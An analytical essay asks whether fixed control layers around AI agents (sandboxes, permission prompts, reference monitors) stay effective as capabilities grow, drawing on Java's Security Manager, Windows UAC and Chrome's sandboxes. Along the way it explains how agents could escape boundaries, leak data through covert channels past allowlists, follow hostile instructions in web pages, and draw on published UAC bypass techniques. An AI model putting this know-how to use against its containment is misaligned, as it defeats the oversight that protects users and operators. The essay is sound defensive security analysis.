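# Does a fixed external control layer stay effective as agent capabilities grow?

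## What an external control layer is, and three meanings of "fixed"

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run code, browse the web and call other services, often over many steps and with nobody watching each one. Developers train agents to behave well, and they also surround them with an external control layer, which is everything outside the model that limits what the agent can reach or do. These limits do not depend on the training. An agent may work in a sandbox, a restricted environment where untrusted code runs with few privileges, or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A network filter may let it contact only some outside destinations (egress control). A permission prompt may hold an action until a person approves it, and written limits may list the systems that the agent should leave alone. Part of the layer belongs to the harness, which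 Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails around a model. The rest is in operating systems and networks.

New models arrive every few months with abilities their predecessors lacked, while the control layer around them may stay the same. Anyone who runs agents needs to know whether that layer still works. Incidents in OpenAI's research environment in 2026 made the question pressing, because the layer has to work when training has failed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as aiming for a hard boundary on what an agent can reach, whether the trouble comes from a user, an attacker or a model that has found an unexpected path. Such a boundary is a limit that software or hardware enforces on what a program may reach. It doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation, so its effectiveness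 depends on how people built it and what they assumed about the program inside.

### The reference monitor

The standard account of what a boundary needs dates from 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer safely, and a panel studied how to do this. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that defenses against outsiders were mostly adequate. The unsolved problem was a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write programs on the machine to seize control of the operating system. An agent with a tool for running code is in roughly the same position, whether or not it is malicious.

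Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every access a program attempts (to data, to other programs, to devices) with a list of what the program's user may do. It must always be invoked, so that no access bypasses it; tamper-proof, so that the programs it checks cannot alter it; and small enough for people to establish, by analysis and testing, that it is correct. The operating systems of the day were too large to meet the last condition. They had 100,000 instructions or more, many of them running with full privileges, and Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate that much code. Security engineers use the term "trusted code" for the code that must work correctly for a boundary to hold, and they try to keep it small for the same reason.

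In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply Anderson's three conditions to the defenses of current agents. Rules written into the prompt meet none of them, because the model may not follow a rule, hostile text in the same input can override it, and nobody can verify in advance what a neural network will do with it. Checks outside the model can do better, but only on the paths they cover, and the researchers found that the checks in three widely used coding agents left some paths uncovered. They grade the sandbox around the whole agent as meeting all three conditions, which seems generous. They count a defense as verifiable if people can check its policy in advance, whereas Anderson required that people be able to check the mechanism itself, and a sandbox may rest on an operating system kernel far larger than the systems he had little hope of validating.

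The same study compares agents with 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks and finds that 11 carried over intact and 65 are missing. Most of the missing ones are protections. Agents acquired the functions of an operating system in about three years, and their designers treated the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating system designers assume that any running program may be hostile. The two groups started from different threat models, which are the stated assumptions about who or what may attack, and with which abilities and aims.

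A monitor also needs isolation, so that the agent can't act without going through it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a gate that checks a formal obligation before executing an agent's request, and states that the checking is complete only if isolation leaves the agent no other way to act. The formal guarantees in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) likewise depend on the monitor being correct, uncompromised and in the path of every relevant event. A proof about the monitor therefore doesn't cover an agent that finds a way around it.

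### Least privilege and the confinement problem

A monitor enforces a list of permissions, and someone has to decide what goes on the list. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving every program and every user only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. It limits the damage from both accidents and attacks, because a program cannot misuse access it does not have.

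Least privilege depends more on the agent's ability than it seems to. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of an access token, a string of characters that lets its holder use a service. Narrowing the token's scope is the obvious precaution, but it assumes there are things the agent cannot do with a limited token, and that assumption weakens as models improve. Anthropic's engineers instead made the tokens inaccessible from the sandbox where the agent's code runs. The agent can still use the service through an intermediary that holds the token.

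Even a perfect list leaves open the problem that Lampson (1973) described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to make sure it cannot pass the data to its owner. Blocking access to other files is not enough, because the program can leak data through channels it needs for its job. In one of Lampson's examples, the program encodes information in the bill that its owner must receive for its use. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits, but eliminating it takes far more drastic measures. The program can also leak data through covert channels, which were never intended for communication, such as its effect on the machine's speed. Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would be sufficient, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. A less demanding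 alternative, for customers who could accept some leakage, was to limit the capacity of the covert channels.

An agent's permitted channels can carry much more information than a bill. An allowlist, which permits only listed destinations or actions, can restrict whom the agent contacts but not what its messages contain. The guarantees in *Alignment Contracts* don't cover content hidden inside allowed payloads, which is the problem Lampson described fifty years ago. Inspecting the messages is difficult too, because whether an action is authorized often depends on what the user intended, and nobody can specify that fully in advance. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor that can only allow or block an action must therefore err towards refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through.

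### Frozen, patched and revised layers

"Fixed" can mean three things here, and the answer to the question depends on which of them one has in mind.

A *frozen* layer keeps the design and code it had on the day of release. It still has all its original flaws, including any that have since become public, when it is used with every later model.

A *patched* layer keeps its design, but its maintainers repair individual flaws as they learn of them. Most software in everyday use is maintained this way.

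A *revised* layer is re-examined, and redesigned if necessary, whenever the program inside it changes. Web browsers, which went from one sandbox to several, are an example.

A revised layer is hardly fixed, though parts of it may be. Anthropic proposes keeping the interfaces between the model, its sandbox and its session log stable, while letting engineers replace the software behind them. It argues that this is needed because a harness encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do, and these become outdated. Its engineers had added resets of the model's working context because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as the context filled. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets no longer served a purpose. Those resets only wasted some effort, but an outdated assumption in a boundary can leave the boundary open.

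The Anderson panel called patching "futile" as a way to reach the security that the Air Force wanted. It knew of successful penetrations of systems that were claimed to be secure because all their known bugs had been fixed. The panel was judging operating systems that had not been designed to be secure, and it explicitly distinguished patching them from rebuilding their weak portions on a better foundation. Its judgment therefore doesn't show that patching a sound design is futile.

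An escape occurs when contained code gains access that its boundary exists to deny. If a coding error caused the escape and one repair closes it, the escape is evidence against freezing the layer but provides little evidence about its design. If the escape worked because the designers had assumed something about the contained program that is no longer true, the repair closes one hole but leaves its cause in place. A boundary is outgrown when its design assumptions no longer fit what it contains or protects, so that repairing single flaws does not restore it. According to Anderson, different uses, environments and threats produce different models of what a secure system is. A boundary can therefore become inadequate without any change to its code.

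### Two pressures from growing capability

A more capable agent is harder for the layer to control because it finds more of the layer's flaws and because people give useful agents more access.

Anderson tied the danger from a malicious user to how much programming the user could do. A user limited to database queries had few tools for taking over the machine, while one with a full programming language had nearly all of them. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a way to quantify this, the work factor, which compares the effort needed to defeat a mechanism with the attacker's resources. In their example, a four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, which may be enough against a person typing guesses at a terminal. A computer that tries a million guesses a second would get through every possibility for the same password in under half a second.

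For many protection mechanisms, they thought no such calculation was possible. The attacker has no list of combinations to try and must search for a mistake in the implementation, and it is very hard to estimate reliably how long that will take. An agent can do this kind of search, and an estimate made with human searchers in mind does not apply to agents.

People face pressure to give agents more access even when the control layer has no flaws. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), twelve months earlier the company would have rejected out of hand the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 the company routinely granted such access, and its developers were more productive for it. Anthropic divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that a failure could do. Better training and safeguards had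 lowered the likelihood, while the potential damage had grown with the agents' abilities.

Users also move boundaries. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts. About 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The layer in use was therefore looser than the one its designers intended, though the figures do not show whether this was because users found the agent useful or because they were tired of prompts. Anthropic published the figures as part of its case for replacing the prompts with an automatic check.

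### The arithmetic of layers and attempts

Engineers seldom want to rely on one boundary. Defense in depth means arranging several, so that the failure of one does not give access, and its appeal comes from multiplication. If three layers each fail once in 100 attempts, and fail independently of one another, the chance that all three fail in the same attempt is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

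Everything here hangs on independence. Suppose that the three layers also share a flaw, perhaps in an operating system kernel on which all of them rely, and that this flaw defeats all three together once in 1,000 attempts. The total is then

1/1,000 + (999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1/1,000,

about a thousand times worse than the calculation without the shared flaw. A fourth layer on the same kernel would barely change it.

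Anthropic's study of auto mode, the automatic check in Claude Code, gives a rough measure of such dependence. Each of 1,053 paid testers, working in an artificial coding environment, saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission prompts, and the automatic check judged the same commands. The testers stopped 143 and the automatic check stopped 937. Of the 116 that the automatic check let through, the testers stopped only 6, so 110 got past both. If the two checks had been independent, about 100 would have. The excess is small only because the testers missed so many commands anyway. They caught about 15% of the commands that the automatic check also caught, but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the two tended to miss some of the same kinds of command.

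Repetition works against the defender as well. A layer that fails with probability p in one attempt fails at least once in n independent attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a control layer fails on average once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Over 5,000 attempts, it is more than 99 percent. Anthropic concedes that any probabilistic defense has a miss rate above zero, and agents that work for hours in many sessions at once make many attempts. Better agents may also raise the failure rate per attempt. If it rises to one in 100, the chance of at least one failure reaches 63 percent after only 100 attempts.

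The formula fits a check that errs more or less at random, but it fits a software flaw less well. An agent that cannot find the flaw may fail a thousand times, while an agent that has found it may get through on every attempt until someone repairs it. The attempts are also not independent if the agent learns from failed ones. Testers who measure a failure rate with one model are therefore measuring the layer and that model together, and they have to measure it again for the next model.

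## Java's Security Manager and Windows User Account Control

A control layer can also weaken even if the programs inside it become no more capable, because the software around it grows or people change how they use it. Two permission systems with long public records weakened this way. Java's Security Manager restricted some of the code inside a running program, and User Account Control restricts the programs an administrator runs on Windows.

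### How Java confined applets

One early use of the Java programming language was the applet, a small program that a web browser downloaded and ran when the user opened a page. The user had no reason to trust the applet's author, so Java ran it in a sandbox without access to the machine's files or network. Java's Security Manager, which InfoQ (2021) dates to 1996, enforced these limits.

*JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), a formal proposal to the Java project, recounts how the Security Manager's rules changed. In Java 1.0, the library called the Security Manager before any sensitive operation, such as opening a file. The Security Manager refused requests from applets and approved requests from code on the user's own machine. Java 1.0 had only eight core packages, so it was feasible for its programmers to put a check before every sensitive operation.

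This division between remote and local code did not last. Some applets needed to do more, so Java's maintainers let developers sign them, and a signed applet could have the same access as local code. Java 1.1 also added database connections, calls to programs on other machines and other powerful functions, which any trusted code could use. The maintainers therefore redesigned the Security Manager in Java 1.2 around least privilege. All code started as untrusted, and users granted specific permissions to specific pieces of code.

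To decide on a request, the redesigned system examined the call stack, the chain of calls in progress that had led to the operation. Suppose an applet calls a library, which calls a second library, which tries to open a file. All three are on the stack. If P₁ is the set of permissions of the code that made the latest call, P₂ that of the code that called it, and so on back to Pₙ, the file opens only if the permission to read it is in

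P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

Every piece of code in the call chain must have the permission. Otherwise, an applet could access a file by having a more trusted library open it.

The rule also blocks harmless requests. In *JEP 486*, a later proposal, Mullan and Buckley give the example of a program that may not read files but wants to know the local time. Java's time library must read a time zone file to answer, and the stack check would refuse because the program is in the call chain. The library therefore asserts its own permission, which makes the check stop at the library and ignore earlier callers, including the program.

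### The library as trusted code

Whenever a library asserts its permission like this, its programmer must ensure that no caller can misuse the assertion. By the time of *JEP 486*, more than 1,000 methods (callable pieces of library code) had to check permissions and more than 1,200 had to assert their own. A forgotten check or careless assertion in any of them could let code escape the sandbox. Security therefore depended on much of the Java library, not just the Security Manager.

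Risk accumulates over repeated checks as it does over repeated attempts. If each of 2,200 checks and assertions independently has one chance in 1,000 of containing an exploitable mistake, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999²²⁰⁰, or about 89 percent. With 50 checks and assertions, it would be about 5 percent. Nobody knows the true rate of mistakes, but every addition to the library lowers the chance of having none, even if the programmers stay as careful as they were.

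Checking each method separately was not enough either. According to Mullan, some permissions let code perform a series of individually safe operations whose combined effect should have required a more powerful permission.

The design was weak from the start when judged by Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor. The Security Manager checked a request only if the library's programmers had remembered to call it. It ran in the same process as the code it confined, and only the Java language's safety rules separated the two, whereas an operating system can use the processor's hardware to protect its kernel from programs. Java 1.0 may have been small enough for people to check, but later versions weren't.

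In August 2012 and again in January 2013, attackers exploited flaws in Java 7 before Oracle, which leads Java's development, had fixed them. Applets on malicious web pages escaped the sandbox and ran with the user's own privileges. People had trusted the sandbox because Java rules out many common memory errors and its library checked sensitive calls, but the flaws were in that library. In January 2013 the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java in their browsers. It kept this advice in place after Oracle released a fix because it expected more flaws, in effect treating the applet sandbox as an outgrown boundary. Oracle removed the applet plug-in from its version of Java in 2018, when browsers were already abandoning plug-ins generally.

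### Withdrawal in favor of lower boundaries

Eight years after the attacks, Mullan proposed to deprecate the Security Manager for removal, which means warning developers that a later version will drop it. Java 17 deprecated it in 2021. With applets gone, the threat that had justified the Security Manager had receded, and Mullan thought the mechanism was of little use against the remaining threats. It could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on an industry list from 2020.

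Mullan and Buckley explain that most attacks now involve malicious data, such as a crafted document that a legitimate program reads. In such an attack, the user trusts all the code on the stack, and that code may well have the permissions the attacker needs. AI agents create the same problem for their control layers, because an agent that follows hostile instructions on a web page is still the user's agent, with the user's permissions.

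The Java 1.2 redesign also aimed to limit the damage from accidental flaws in local programs, but few developers used it for this. A developer who only wanted to restrict a program's file reading to one directory had to identify and grant every other permission the program needed, because the system could not express "everything except reading files". The stack check added to this work, because an application needed all the permissions its libraries needed unless the library programmers had carefully asserted the libraries' own permissions, so many developers granted everything. The checks also slowed programs down, so Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line.

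Java's maintainers still had to review every change to the methods that checked or asserted permissions, on behalf of a tiny number of applications. In Mullan and Buckley's experience, most of these blindly granted all permissions to their own code. The warnings in Java 17 had caused hardly any discussion, and several projects that had supported the Security Manager, including the web server Tomcat, had since dropped it. JDK 24, the 2025 release of Java's development kit, permanently disabled the Security Manager. A program that tries to switch it on now gets an error, and Oracle plans to remove the rest of its programming interface, according to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*.

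Mullan and Buckley recommend confining Java programs from outside. They suggest containers (isolated environments that share the host's operating system kernel), hypervisors (software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart), and the sandboxes built into operating systems. Java code must send the operating system a request to open a file, whichever library method it uses. A check on that request covers all of those methods, including ones not yet written. The kernel or hypervisor becomes the trusted code, and it has its own flaws, but it doesn't grow whenever Java does.

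Some users objected. Bateman's *New candidate JEP* (2024) is a reply on the project's mailing list to one of them, Lothar Kimmeringer, who had used the Security Manager to control which other programs his application could start. Doing this through the operating system would tie the application to particular systems, which he had chosen Java twenty years earlier to avoid. The campaign page *Discuss JEP 411* argues more broadly that most applications don't need everything a Java program can do, such as opening network connections or compiling and running new code, and that the Security Manager let their owners turn off what they didn't need. Firmstone's *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security* also appeals to least privilege.

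The objectors have a point, because a boundary around the whole process cannot distinguish between the pieces of code inside it. If an application may contact a database, every library it has loaded may too, including one an attacker has tampered with. The Security Manager could in principle give the application and its libraries different permissions, but hardly anyone used it that way, and Java's maintainers preferred a coarser boundary that people would use.

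### Elevation prompts and automatic elevation in Windows

Windows users often worked in accounts with administrator rights, so any program they started could change the whole system. Windows Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC) to reduce this danger while letting people keep those accounts. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), a post by a Microsoft security engineer, describes the mechanism. When an administrator signs in, Windows creates two access tokens, which are records of a user's identity and privileges that the system attaches to each program. One token carries full administrator rights and the other is restricted. Programs normally run with the restricted token. If a program needs the full token, Windows shows an elevation prompt, which the user can approve or refuse.

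The main weakness of the design was that both tokens belong to the same account. A restricted program and a privileged one share the user's files and the user's part of the registry, the database where Windows keeps settings. The restricted program can therefore change something that the privileged one will later read and act on. Many of the classic UAC bypasses relied on this sharing.

Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown security flaws, published a short history of UAC in January 2026. According to that history, UAC soon proved not to be a hard boundary, and Microsoft downgraded it to a "security feature", so fixing bypasses was no longer a priority. Even so, a program on Vista could not easily gain administrator rights silently, because most ways of gaining them still triggered a prompt.

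Windows Vista showed users many prompts, and frequent prompts encourage people to approve without reading, as they now do with AI agents. In Windows 7, Microsoft reduced the number of prompts by letting some of its own programs gain administrator rights automatically. Users could still choose to see every prompt, but few changed the default. Attackers found ways to use these programs to gain administrator rights without triggering a prompt.

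Spoofy calls the result a "huge hole" in the Windows security model. Removing automatic elevation closes off roughly 92 software components and 23 applications that could elevate without a prompt, along with 11 known ways of making a privileged program load an attacker's code. None of this required a coding error in UAC. Microsoft had given up some protection for convenience, and each program on its approved list became trusted code. Programmers had written these programs to manage a computer, not to resist a hostile program running in the same account.

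### Microsoft's list of boundaries

Microsoft publishes its criteria for fixing a reported Windows flaw with a security update. The flaw must violate the purpose of a security boundary or a security feature, and it must be severe enough. If it meets both criteria, Microsoft intends to fix it where commercially reasonable. Otherwise, by default, Microsoft will only consider fixing it in a future version of Windows.

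The document dates from 2018, and Microsoft last revised it in May 2026. It names ten boundaries, including those between users, between ordinary programs and the kernel, and between virtual machines. A component that Microsoft has not named is not a boundary. Microsoft left some out deliberately, such as ordinary Windows Server containers, which share a kernel. It advises anyone hosting customers who may be hostile to one another to use containers separated by a hypervisor.

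Microsoft lists UAC in a separate table of defense-in-depth features, whose flaws it does not commit to fixing, and it pays no bounties for reports of UAC flaws. It reasons that bypassing such a feature poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker must also have broken a security boundary or tricked someone. But an attacker who has tricked an administrator into running a malicious program has already met that condition, and UAC is then what stands between the program and administrator rights. Microsoft also states that the separation between an administrator and the main Windows kernel is not a security boundary. A program started by an administrator would therefore cross no boundary that Microsoft commits to fixing on its way to controlling that kernel.

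Publishing the list was still useful because it shows anyone who builds on Windows which protections Microsoft has committed to fixing, and lets Microsoft concentrate its repairs on them. But flaws in everything else accumulate. Project Zero counts 81 techniques in UACMe, a public collection of UAC bypasses. Major Windows updates have closed some of them, but others still work silently on the latest version of Windows 11, and malware regularly uses known bypasses. Outsiders also have less reason to report flaws they find. Project Zero's researcher had known for years about a Windows behavior that might have allowed a bypass, but saw no point in reporting it because UAC was not a boundary.

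The official classification made UAC less like a patched layer and more like a frozen one. UAC's code kept changing, but nobody had committed to fixing security holes once they became public.

### Administrator Protection

Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) describes a newer Windows feature of the same name that addresses the problem of the shared account. Users sign in with restricted rights. When a program needs more, they confirm the request through Windows Hello sign-in, which can use a PIN, fingerprint or face. Windows then creates a token for a separate, hidden administrator account, gives it to that one program and destroys it when the program ends. The hidden account has its own files and settings. The feature also removes nearly all automatic elevation.

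Windows had long had a safer way to elevate that resembles Administrator Protection. If the user was not an administrator, somebody else could type the name and password of a separate administrator account into the prompt. The two accounts shared no files or settings, and the restricted user's programs could not assume the administrator's identity. This was impractical for everyday use because people would have had to share an administrator's password. Administrator Protection instead uses a hidden account that has no password to share. The two sets of rights therefore belong to different users, and the separation between users is one of the ten boundaries on Microsoft's list.

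Spoofy reports that Microsoft tested 79 known UAC bypasses against the new feature and that all but one were "fully or partially" mitigated, with fixes for the last in development. This test measures resistance to known attacks. Microsoft also invited Project Zero's researcher to examine the feature before its release, and the researcher found nine ways to gain administrator rights without a prompt. Microsoft fixed all nine, some before the release and the rest in later security updates.

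In a second post, Google Project Zero (2026) traces five of the nine flaws to a single long-standing part of UAC. Another came from the interaction of five Windows behaviors, and the researcher found it hard to point to any specific bug. Microsoft had added the hidden account but kept much of the old code for elevating programs, along with almost twenty years of unrepaired bypasses. The researcher wanted a bolder design, perhaps one that grants a user specific extra rights for specific tasks, and guessed that Microsoft had held back because existing applications depend on the old behavior.

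Project Zero's researcher still considers Administrator Protection an improvement on UAC and a boundary that Microsoft should be able to defend, unless more serious design problems emerge. Never working as an administrator is still the safest option. Malware may also gain administrator privileges by tricking the user into accepting a prompt, which the separate account does not prevent.

A compatibility problem with existing applications also delayed Administrator Protection. Microsoft had released it in an optional update but had disabled it by December 1, 2025. Another flaw became public in June 2026. STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026) lists its severity as 7.8 out of 10, with an official fix and no known attacks. Microsoft made the feature available again on August 27, 2026, for all the main editions of Windows 11, but left it off by default. It does not yet cover Windows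 Server or Microsoft's cloud desktops.

In an earlier post for developers, Microsoft presented Administrator Protection's separate profile as a "new security boundary". Microsoft now states in its notes for the August release, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), that Administrator Protection is not formally classified as a security boundary, and the feature is absent from the list of ten. The fixes to date suggest that Microsoft treats bypasses as security flaws anyway, but it has not committed to continuing to do so, and the same lack of commitment allowed UAC's flaws to accumulate.

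Java's maintainers and Microsoft responded in opposite ways to permission systems that no longer worked well. The Java project withdrew the Security Manager and directed users to stronger boundaries outside the program, which caused little disruption because few people still used it. Microsoft could not withdraw UAC because ordinary Windows use depends on it. It first declared that UAC was not a security boundary, and much later rebuilt the separation between standard and administrator rights. Most Windows machines still use the old design because the replacement is off by default.

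### The case that both were useful

Defenders can fairly say that both systems were useful for years. The Security Manager let people open web pages containing strangers' programs while the Java library was small enough to check. UAC made it normal for administrators to run most programs with restricted rights. *S 4.340 Use of Windows User Account Control UAC in Windows Vista*, a safeguard in a German catalog of security measures, describes it as a way to apply least privilege. UAC also stops programs that don't try to get around it, which covers accidents and careless software. Spoofy expects Administrator Protection to show far fewer prompts than Vista did, because developers have since removed many needless demands for administrator rights.

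No figures show how many attacks either system prevented, but the argument that a weak boundary can be worth having is convincing when most of the programs inside it are not trying to leave. The boundary gives much less protection against a program that looks for a way out, and finding one gets easier as knowledge of bypasses spreads. The first people to bypass UAC had to understand Windows well, whereas an agent that can search the web and run code could start from the 81 techniques published in UACMe.

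## Web browsers, from one sandbox to several

A web browser has much the same job as Java's applet sandbox had, because nearly every page contains code the user has no reason to trust. Browser makers can't drop JavaScript, the language of that code, the way Oracle eventually dropped applets, because most of the web would break. They have instead rebuilt the boundary around it. Google's engineers have published detailed accounts of their redesigns of Chrome and its open-source base, Chromium, including the attacks each design didn't cover.

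### The single-process browser

Most early browsers followed the design of Mosaic, released in 1993, and ran as a single process. A process is a running program whose memory the operating system keeps separate from that of other programs. In a single-process browser, the code that displays web pages shares memory and privileges with the code that saves files and stores passwords.

These browsers did separate web sites from one another. Their own software enforced the same-origin policy, which bars a page's scripts from reading data that belongs to other sites. The policy works against a hostile page as long as the browser has no flaw that the page can exploit, but the design did not account for an attacker who knew of such a flaw. Barth, Jackson and Reis point out in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* that this attacker could take over the whole browser and often run any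 program with the user's privileges. Internet Explorer 7's protected mode on Windows Vista stopped the attacker from changing the user's files, but not from reading them.

Such flaws were common. Between July 2007 and July 2008, the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari patched 129 security flaws, 54 of which let an attacker run code. The rest of an attack cost little. Barth and colleagues estimated that an attacker could set up a suitable web site for about $5, and in an earlier study they had attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50.

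### Chromium's sandbox of 2008

Chromium's designers therefore assumed that the attacker has a website, can get the user to visit it, and knows an unpatched flaw that lets a page run any code the attacker chooses. They wanted to keep this attacker from installing lasting malware, recording what the user types into other programs, or reading the user's files.

The browser has two modules. The rendering engine interprets pages and runs their scripts in a sandbox, with a Windows access token so restricted that nearly every access check fails. The browser kernel, which is part of the browser, not the operating system, handles files, passwords, windows and the network with the user's privileges. The rendering engine can get anything from outside its sandbox only through requests to the browser kernel.

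The designers put the code with the worst security record into the sandbox, and most of that code interprets untrusted files. Even the small icon that a web site shows in the browser's window is decoded there. The browser kernel downloads the icon, passes it to the sandboxed rendering engine, and gets back a plain grid of pixels, so a flaw in the image decoder does not give an attacker control of the browser kernel. Uploading a file requires the user's permission, which the browser kernel gets without an extra prompt. It shows the file picker itself and treats the user's choice as permission to upload that file.

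Barth and colleagues tested the division by asking which part of Chromium each of the 129 flaws would have been in. They placed 87 (67.4 percent) in the rendering engine. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run code, they placed 38 (70.4 percent) in the rendering engine, where the sandbox would have contained them, and 11 in the browser kernel. They could not assign the remaining 5. Eight of the 11 came from poor checking of the inputs to operating system requests. Another sandbox would not have helped much with those eight, because some part of the browser must make those requests. Barth and colleagues concluded that the architecture "extracts most of the security benefits of sandboxing" while remaining fast and compatible with existing sites.

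That conclusion depends on the threat model, which explicitly excluded attacks between web sites. An attacker who took over the rendering engine could act as any site, read the cookies that keep users signed in, and obtain every password stored in the browser. Several research browsers had already isolated sites from one another, but they broke existing pages or required site owners to opt in. Chromium's designers prioritized compatibility and left the rendering engine to enforce the same-origin policy so that the browser kernel's checks could stay simple.

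A flaw discovered before Chrome's first beta release, in the code that reads XML, a common data format, let a web page request data it should not have had. The browser kernel blocked requests for the user's files but allowed requests for data from other web sites, so a hostile page could still have read data from the user's bank. The boundary worked as designed, because it was not meant to protect one site's data from another.

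The evaluation may also have been too optimistic about the browser kernel. People had found the 129 flaws in browsers where attackers often needed only a flaw in the page-reading code, so they had little special reason to look elsewhere. Once a sandbox surrounds that code, attackers have a reason to search the browser kernel. The kernel had about 700,000 lines of trusted code, far more than Anderson had thought anyone could validate. Plug-ins such as Flash also ran outside the sandbox by default, with the user's full privileges.

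### Site Isolation and Spectre

Ten years later, web sites held much more private data, and the attacks that the 2008 design did not try to stop had become attractive. Flash and other plug-ins were disappearing, so attackers turned to the rendering engine. Chrome ran roughly one rendering process per tab, and when a page embedded a page from another site, Chrome put both in the same process. A hostile page could therefore load a victim's site into its own process, where only the rendering engine's checks separated the two.

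*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes the redesign that followed. Its threat model covers an attacker who controls a rendering process and can lie to the rest of the browser about which site the process is displaying. It also covers a weaker attacker who cannot lie to the browser but can read any data in the process's memory. Spectre, a family of attacks on processors that researchers disclosed in January 2018, made the weaker attack possible without a flaw in the browser.

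Spectre exploits a technique processors use to save time. When a program reaches a decision, such as whether a requested item is within a list, the processor predicts the outcome and keeps working before the answer is available. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and returns to the correct path. But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Because cached data is faster to read, a hostile program can time its reads to infer what the processor handled during the discarded work. That may include data the software's checks would have blocked, so data can leak even when every check is correct.

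Before Spectre, browser designers assumed that software checks could keep data private inside a process that also ran hostile code. Spectre showed that this assumption was false even when the browser had no bugs, because the attack exploits the way processors guess which instructions to run next. Manufacturers were unlikely to give up this guessing because it makes processors much faster.

Browser makers first tried to repair the old design. They made scripts' clocks less precise, but attackers can build clocks in many other ways and can amplify small delays until a coarse clock is enough. Browser makers also changed their JavaScript compilers to block the guessing where it was dangerous. This slowed some work by up to 15 percent, and the number of attack variants kept growing. Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that the approach was impractical. The shared rendering process had become an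 outgrown boundary, because no set of repairs could restore the assumption it relied on.

Site Isolation gives each web site its own rendering process, so that a hostile page's process contains little worth stealing. If a page embeds one from another site, Chrome runs the two in separate processes and combines their output elsewhere. A filter in the browser's network code keeps several types of data from other sites out of the process. These measures are enough against an attacker who can only read the process's memory. Some attackers can also make the process misreport its site, so the privileged part of the browser records which site each process belongs to and refuses its requests for any other site's data.

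The work took five years and added or changed almost 450,000 lines of code. Chrome needed 9 to 13 percent more memory, and pages took under 2.25 percent longer to start appearing. Returning to an earlier page slowed down more, by 28 percent in the faster cases (from 177 to 227 milliseconds). The change let Google restore the precise clocks and remove the compiler's defenses. Google was lucky to have begun the project years before Spectre, to contain ordinary flaws in the rendering engine. If it had begun in January 2018, a five-year project would have ended around 2023.

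Chrome's developers received nine reports of ways around the same-origin policy in the six months before they turned on Site Isolation for desktop users in mid-2018, and two in the six months after, both of which Site Isolation mitigated. These numbers are small. Reis and colleagues expected researchers and attackers to turn to what the new design did not cover, and they had already seen 14 flaws that exposed images or media from other sites. Chrome still let those files into a page's process because so many pages embed them.

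The design also depends on the operating system and the processor to keep processes apart. Attacks related to Spectre can leak data between processes, as they can between virtual machines. Reis and colleagues left defending against those attacks to the makers of processors and operating systems.

### A sandbox for the JavaScript engine

Site Isolation limited what attackers could steal from a rendering process but did not make it harder to get into one. Attackers usually got in through memory corruption, in which a flaw makes a program write to memory where it shouldn't. According to the developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a rendering process, and 60% of the flaws were in V8.

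The usual remedies do little for a JavaScript engine. To run scripts quickly, V8 translates them into machine code while they run, and its compiler leaves out checks that seem unnecessary. Suppose a script checks that a list is long enough, then shortens it in a way the compiler fails to account for. The compiler leaves out a second check, and the resulting machine code writes past the end of the list. Rewriting the compiler in a memory-safe language would not help, because that would prevent such errors in the compiler itself but not in the machine code it produces. V8 could do without the compiler, but demanding scripts would run 1.5 to 10 times slower or worse, and about half of the exploited flaws had been in other parts of V8.

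V8's developers therefore assumed that attackers would keep corrupting V8's memory and tried to contain the damage. The V8 Sandbox is a region inside the rendering process that holds the objects scripts work with. Programs normally refer to data by its full memory address, and an attacker who overwrites an address can reach any part of the process. In the sandbox, V8 stores a distance from the start of the region instead, as a 40-bit number. Forty bits allow

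2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

values, one for each byte of the terabyte of address space that V8 reserves. Whatever distance the attacker writes, it leads to a place inside the region. For data outside it, V8 stores a reference to an entry in a protected table. All this slows typical work by about 1 percent or less.

The threat model is easy to test because V8's developers can let a test program read and write everything inside the sandbox and use software to detect any damage outside it. This tests the boundary without depending on how good an attacker is at finding flaws in V8. The threat model doesn't cover flaws elsewhere in the rendering process, such as in an image decoder. The outer sandbox remains the defense against those.

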